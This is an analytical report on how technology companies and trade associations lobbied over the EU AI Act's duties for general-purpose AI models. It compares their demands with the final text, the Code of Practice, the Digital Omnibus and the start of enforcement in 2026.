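But Microsoft, which was not a member of CCIA Europe, disagreed with it about which draft was better. Microsoft complained that the Council's draft would treat many low-risk general-purpose systems as high-risk, and welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach", provided that negotiators deleted the references to independent experts. It may have preferred a text aimed at the underlying models because it sells many general-purpose tools to businesses.

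The US government also sent EU policymakers a non-paper with suggested edits in August 2023, which recommended that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, citing Politico. In October, Bloomberg reported on a State Department analysis of Parliament's text. According to TNW's summary of that report, *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023), American officials found some of the rules on large language models "vague or undefined" and objected that Parliament had focused on the risks of developing models instead of the risks of using them. They also warned that only large companies could afford to comply. Mintz's *Foreshadowing Biden's AI Executive Order* (2023) says the analysis included line-by-line revisions, so it may be the August non-paper, but neither report establishes this.

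By October the negotiators were considering tiered rules. The strictest duties, including regular checks by outside auditors, would apply only to "very capable foundation models". The Future Society, a policy organisation, estimated that about ten providers would fall into this tier, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

Microsoft adapted quickly, proposing in a paper of 13 October that the Act's rules for foundation models cover "only the most capable category of models". Corporate Europe Observatory takes the date as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge, because the press first reported the tiers on 17 October. That is possible, but the idea was not new. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested in June that some duties should apply only to the most influential providers, and Google had written in early September that the Act should cover only the most capable models,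 and only in high-risk uses.

In its October paper, Google (2023) still asked negotiators to regulate general-purpose systems only in high-risk applications, and called thresholds based on computing power or the number of users unsuitable. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google wanted the tier for advanced models rejected, but the recommendation in the paper concerns a neighbouring tier, for "general purpose systems at scale". For the most advanced models, Google proposed a code of practice that the Commission would write with industry and AI experts.

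Whichever tier Google meant, it still wanted the law to regulate only how people used a model, while Microsoft now accepted that a model's capabilities could create duties for its maker. Self-interest does not obviously explain this central disagreement, since both companies were on The Future Society's list.

### The joint letters

Fifteen associations signed the *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) on 29 September, a few days before a round of negotiations. CCIA Europe led the effort. The other signatories included AmCham EU, BSA, ITI, DOT Europe (which represents internet companies in Brussels), the European Tech Alliance, and national associations from France, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia.

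The signatories asked that the Act regulate general-purpose AI and foundation models only when used for high-risk applications. They wanted developers to be able to forbid high-risk uses or limit their liability for third parties' actions. Their other demands were a shorter list of high-risk uses, narrower bans, no duplication of existing laws, and support for open-source AI.

On 27 November, near the end of the talks, six associations issued a *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023). BSA, CCIA, ITI, DOT Europe and the German internet association eco had all signed in September, and the Developers Alliance was new. AmCham EU did not sign, but it did not necessarily disagree, because the six described themselves as representing information technology companies.

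The November statement dealt almost entirely with models and copyright, and the six no longer asked for the right to forbid high-risk uses. They objected that negotiators planned to identify "highly capable" or "high impact" models by criteria with no clear link to the risk of the systems built on them. They argued that any technical measure should rest on scientific consensus and follow consultation with industry, academics and civil society. They also wanted the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for sharing information between foundation model providers and deployers, which went further than the September signatories' request for a fair sharing of relevant information.

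### Did the objections ease as the rules narrowed?

Microsoft's position changed in response to Parliament's article, at least on paper, but the associations' positions mostly did not. In July, September and November, they argued that the law should regulate uses, not technologies. In November, six associations did discuss how to design obligations for foundation models, as if some were now inevitable. But CCIA Europe had already allowed for that possibility in July, when it opposed them but said that any obligations lawmakers did adopt should be proportionate and technically feasible.

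The tiers addressed one of the industry's best arguments, that the law would burden the makers of harmless models. A program that recognises straight lines would clearly not count as a very capable foundation model. But the tiers also exposed lawmakers to a new objection, because computing power is at most a rough sign of danger. People may use an enormous model mainly to write emails, while a much smaller one can do harm in a hospital.

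Narrowing the rules also did little for the companies with the most at stake. If the strictest duties applied to only about ten providers, a small European developer would escape them, but Google, Meta and Amazon, all members of CCIA Europe, would not. The proposals also never applied only to those few providers. The Spanish Presidency's compromise, dated the day after the November statement, still gave every provider of a general-purpose model some duties, including the copyright summary that the industry had opposed since July.

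## Did the campaign change the law?

The associations failed to keep general-purpose models out of the AI Act. Negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places binding duties on every maker of these models, but the duties are lighter than those in Parliament's Article 28b, and much lighter for most companies. It is hard to say how much the American campaign contributed to the lighter duties, because European companies and three large member states were asking for much the same thing.

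### The demands and the final text

Article 25 deals with high-risk systems and follows the logic the associations had defended. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate, which under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25* includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing.

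Articles 51 to 55 deal with the models themselves. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* covers only models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The rules therefore now exclude programs that recognise straight lines, which resolves CCIA Europe's complaint about them.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*:

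1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give downstream providers the information they need to understand the model and comply with the Act.
3. Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can lift the presumption at a provider's request, or classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, conduct adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents.

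| Demand | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No rules for general-purpose models | Every provider has duties under Article 53 | Lost |
| No automatic high-risk status | A system is high-risk only if its intended purpose is | Won |
| Exemption for providers that exclude high-risk uses | Excluding them removes only the duty to help whoever changes the system's purpose | Partly won |
| No copyright duties | Providers need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Lost |
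| No tier for the most capable models | Articles 51 and 55 create one | Lost |
| Exemption for models used in-house | Narrow exemption for internal processes, closed to models with systemic risk | Partly won |
| Contracts instead of duties | Suppliers to high-risk systems must agree in writing on the help they will give | Partly won |

The two exemptions have little effect. A company that forbids high-risk uses must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market once its maker builds it into a product or service for others. The only exception is a model used for internal processes that are not essential to such a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The rules therefore cover a model in a provider's own search engine or chatbot.

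The industry gained more from what negotiators left out. Article 53 has no equivalent of Article 28b's duties on risk reduction, data governance, quality management, registration and safeguards against illegal output. Providers must disclose their energy consumption, but Article 53 does not require them to reduce it.

Companies such as Google and OpenAI gained less than smaller developers, because Article 55 restores the requirement to mitigate risks for the most capable models and adds incident reporting. Negotiators also lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the Spanish Presidency's draft of 28 November 2023, which worked against the largest companies by covering more models.

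### What the meeting counts show

Most of the evidence of influence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. Its counts are still useful because it explains how it made them.

For the first count, Schyns used records of 35,287 lobby meetings that the website Parltrack collected from Parliament on 16 January 2023. Schyns counted a meeting as about AI if its title or a related field mentioned AI in any language, or if it concerned Parliament's special committee on AI. This gave 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists. Companies accounted for 39% and trade associations for 17%, or 56% together. Google had the most meetings, with 28, and Microsoft had 14.

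Corporate Europe Observatory repeated its count on 12 October 2023. Members of Parliament had reported 277 meetings on AI so far that year. Two-thirds of them (185) were with companies and trade associations, and one in ten were with civil society groups. The busiest month was March, with 67 meetings, when the rapporteurs were proposing obligations for general-purpose AI.

Corporate Europe Observatory attributes seven of the March meetings to the "American Chamber of Commerce", more than Google, Microsoft or OpenAI had. It does not specify which body it means. AmCham EU is the most likely, since its job is to lobby the EU institutions, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in Washington had also lobbied on the Act. The group also says the chamber had been among the most frequent visitors in previous years. This is hard to reconcile with the group's earlier ranking, in which no American chamber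 appears among the ten lobbyists with the most meetings.

The counts have serious gaps. Only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs (the members who follow a law for the other political groups) had to report their meetings, while reporting was voluntary for everyone else. Some who had to report did so only after Schyns contacted them, and the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI. Assistants never had to report, although one told Schyns that they and the political advisers do the drafting.

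"Industry" also includes companies from outside the US, such as Siemens, Bosch and Huawei, which were all in the top ten. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance would count as a trade association alongside CCIA Europe, even though it wanted duties for model makers. A meeting on AI may also have been about facial recognition or medical devices rather than general-purpose AI.

Members of the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the industry meetings but only 23% of those with civil society. According to Schyns, right-of-centre groups also proposed that whoever adapts a general-purpose system to a specific purpose should become its provider, which was the industry's position. The Greens and the Left wanted to classify systems with undetermined uses as high-risk.

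Lobbyists may have persuaded the members they met, or they may have met members who already agreed with them. This pattern fits both explanations equally well. The two groups are also among the largest in Parliament, and they did not simply copy the industry's demands. Renew wanted the original provider to meet the rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the European People's Party wanted a limited conformity assessment that also covered risk management and data governance. That is close to the French text that Google opposed.

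The imbalance was greatest at the Commission. Of the 97 meetings its senior officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff. According to the minutes of a March 2023 meeting, Microsoft asked for regulation focused on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". But the Commission had supported including general-purpose AI since the French proposal of 2022, which suggests that access alone was not enough to get companies what they wanted.

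The final Act contains requirements for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory had concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing them, but it published this while the trilogue was still going on.

### OpenAI's white paper

A case with a specific request and a specific result would be better evidence. Perrigo (2023) reported one in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents that the Commission released under freedom of information rules.

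In September 2022, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper in which it argued that GPT-3 "by itself" was not a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. One proposed amendment would have classed generative AI as high-risk if its text or images could falsely appear authentic and human-made. OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop the amendment and rely on the Act's rules for labelling AI content.

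Parliament's text of June 2023 did not contain the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups. OpenAI had also wanted some uses in education and employment, such as drafting job descriptions, taken off the high-risk list. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that a later exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

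OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked it for the overview, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. It also said it had supported creating a separate category for foundation models.

The timing suggests that the campaign may have changed the law, but the evidence is incomplete. Perrigo reports that the paper went to the Commission and the Council, but Parliament wrote the text that omitted the amendment. Months later, the rapporteurs made a similar proposal, to add some text generators to the high-risk list. Axel Voss of the European People's Party objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". A negotiator could reach that view without OpenAI's help, since most AI-generated text that could pass for human writing is harmless.

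Parliament also replaced the idea with Article 28b instead of leaving generative AI alone. OpenAI wanted a lighter classification and Parliament adopted one, but the case does not show that the white paper was the reason. It also involves a single company, not the associations.

### European opposition

Some member states said from the start that general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation", according to Council minutes of 17 May 2022 that Schyns obtained. They said this four days after the date of the French text and nearly two months before Google sent its paper to the Commission. But American officials had already given EU lawmakers their views in March, so the member states may not have been reacting to the text alone.

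Opposition from European companies grew after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, 150 of them signed an open letter warning that Parliament's rules for foundation models would bring disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. Its three initiators were René Obermann, who chaired the board of Airbus, the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, and Cédric O, a former French digital minister. O was also a co-founding adviser of Mistral AI, a French developer of language models.

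On 23 November 2023, DigitalEurope and national associations issued a joint statement, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*. They opposed a tier for "very capable" models because they thought nobody could measure that capability, and they backed member states that wanted to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. DigitalEurope represented European industry, but its members included American companies.

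The governments' intervention mattered most because they had a vote. France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on 18 November, less than three weeks before the final round of talks. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, they wanted no rules for foundation models in the Act. Instead, developers would follow a code of conduct, publish technical data sheets and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks lay "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", an argument the American associations had made in almost the same words.

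France had its own reason to change sides. When it drafted duties for general-purpose AI in May 2022, it had no large language model company to protect. Mistral started a year later and raised €105 million within weeks. Germany had Aleph Alpha, and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe. Both governments could probably see without Google's help that strict rules might hurt these companies.

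But European and American opposition were partly connected. Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was a major investor in the company. Associations from France and Germany had signed CCIA Europe's letter in September. American companies had also been making the argument that the three governments now adopted for more than a year, although the governments could have found it in the Commission's proposal.

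The three governments also failed to replace binding rules with a code. The Act imposes binding duties and fines, and the code became a means of complying with it. For ordinary models, though, the result is close to the transparency rules that DigitalEurope wanted. Pressure from both sides of the Atlantic probably helped to narrow Article 28b. The governments probably had more influence than the industry associations, because negotiators could ignore an association's letter but needed the support of a majority of member states.

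### The Code of Practice

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission had published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google had proposed in 2023 that the Commission write such a code with industry, but 13 independent experts wrote the published code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Companies that sign it gain legal certainty.

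Most of the large American developers signed the code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. It also lists Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it complies with the rest.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. He also cited a "Stop the Clock" petition from more than three dozen large businesses. Meta is still bound by the Act, so the dispute is about how to comply.

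Providers have a separate duty to summarise their training content, using a template that is less demanding than the industry had feared. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template covers the kinds of source used, such as public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data, and how the provider processed the data, including the removal of illegal content.

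A company that knows what it trained on should be able to fill in the template. But a legal duty to publish a summary does not guarantee that every provider has done so, and a summary can satisfy the template and still be too vague to help a rights holder. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) examine the quality of these summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* and note that the summaries should help people exercise their rights under data protection law as well as copyright.

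### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It argued that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and that companies needed more time. The amendments are now law. They postpone the rules for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

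The Omnibus did not postpone the duties of model makers, and the result is nearly the opposite of what the associations wanted in 2022. In December 2026, the company that trains a language model has binding duties under the Act, while the small firm that turns it into a tool for screening CVs has another year before the high-risk rules apply to it.

The Commission could not enforce the model rules until 2 August 2026. Since then its AI Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

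The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have their documentation ready and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response.

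*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other groups asked the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They were particularly concerned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about their own models, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.
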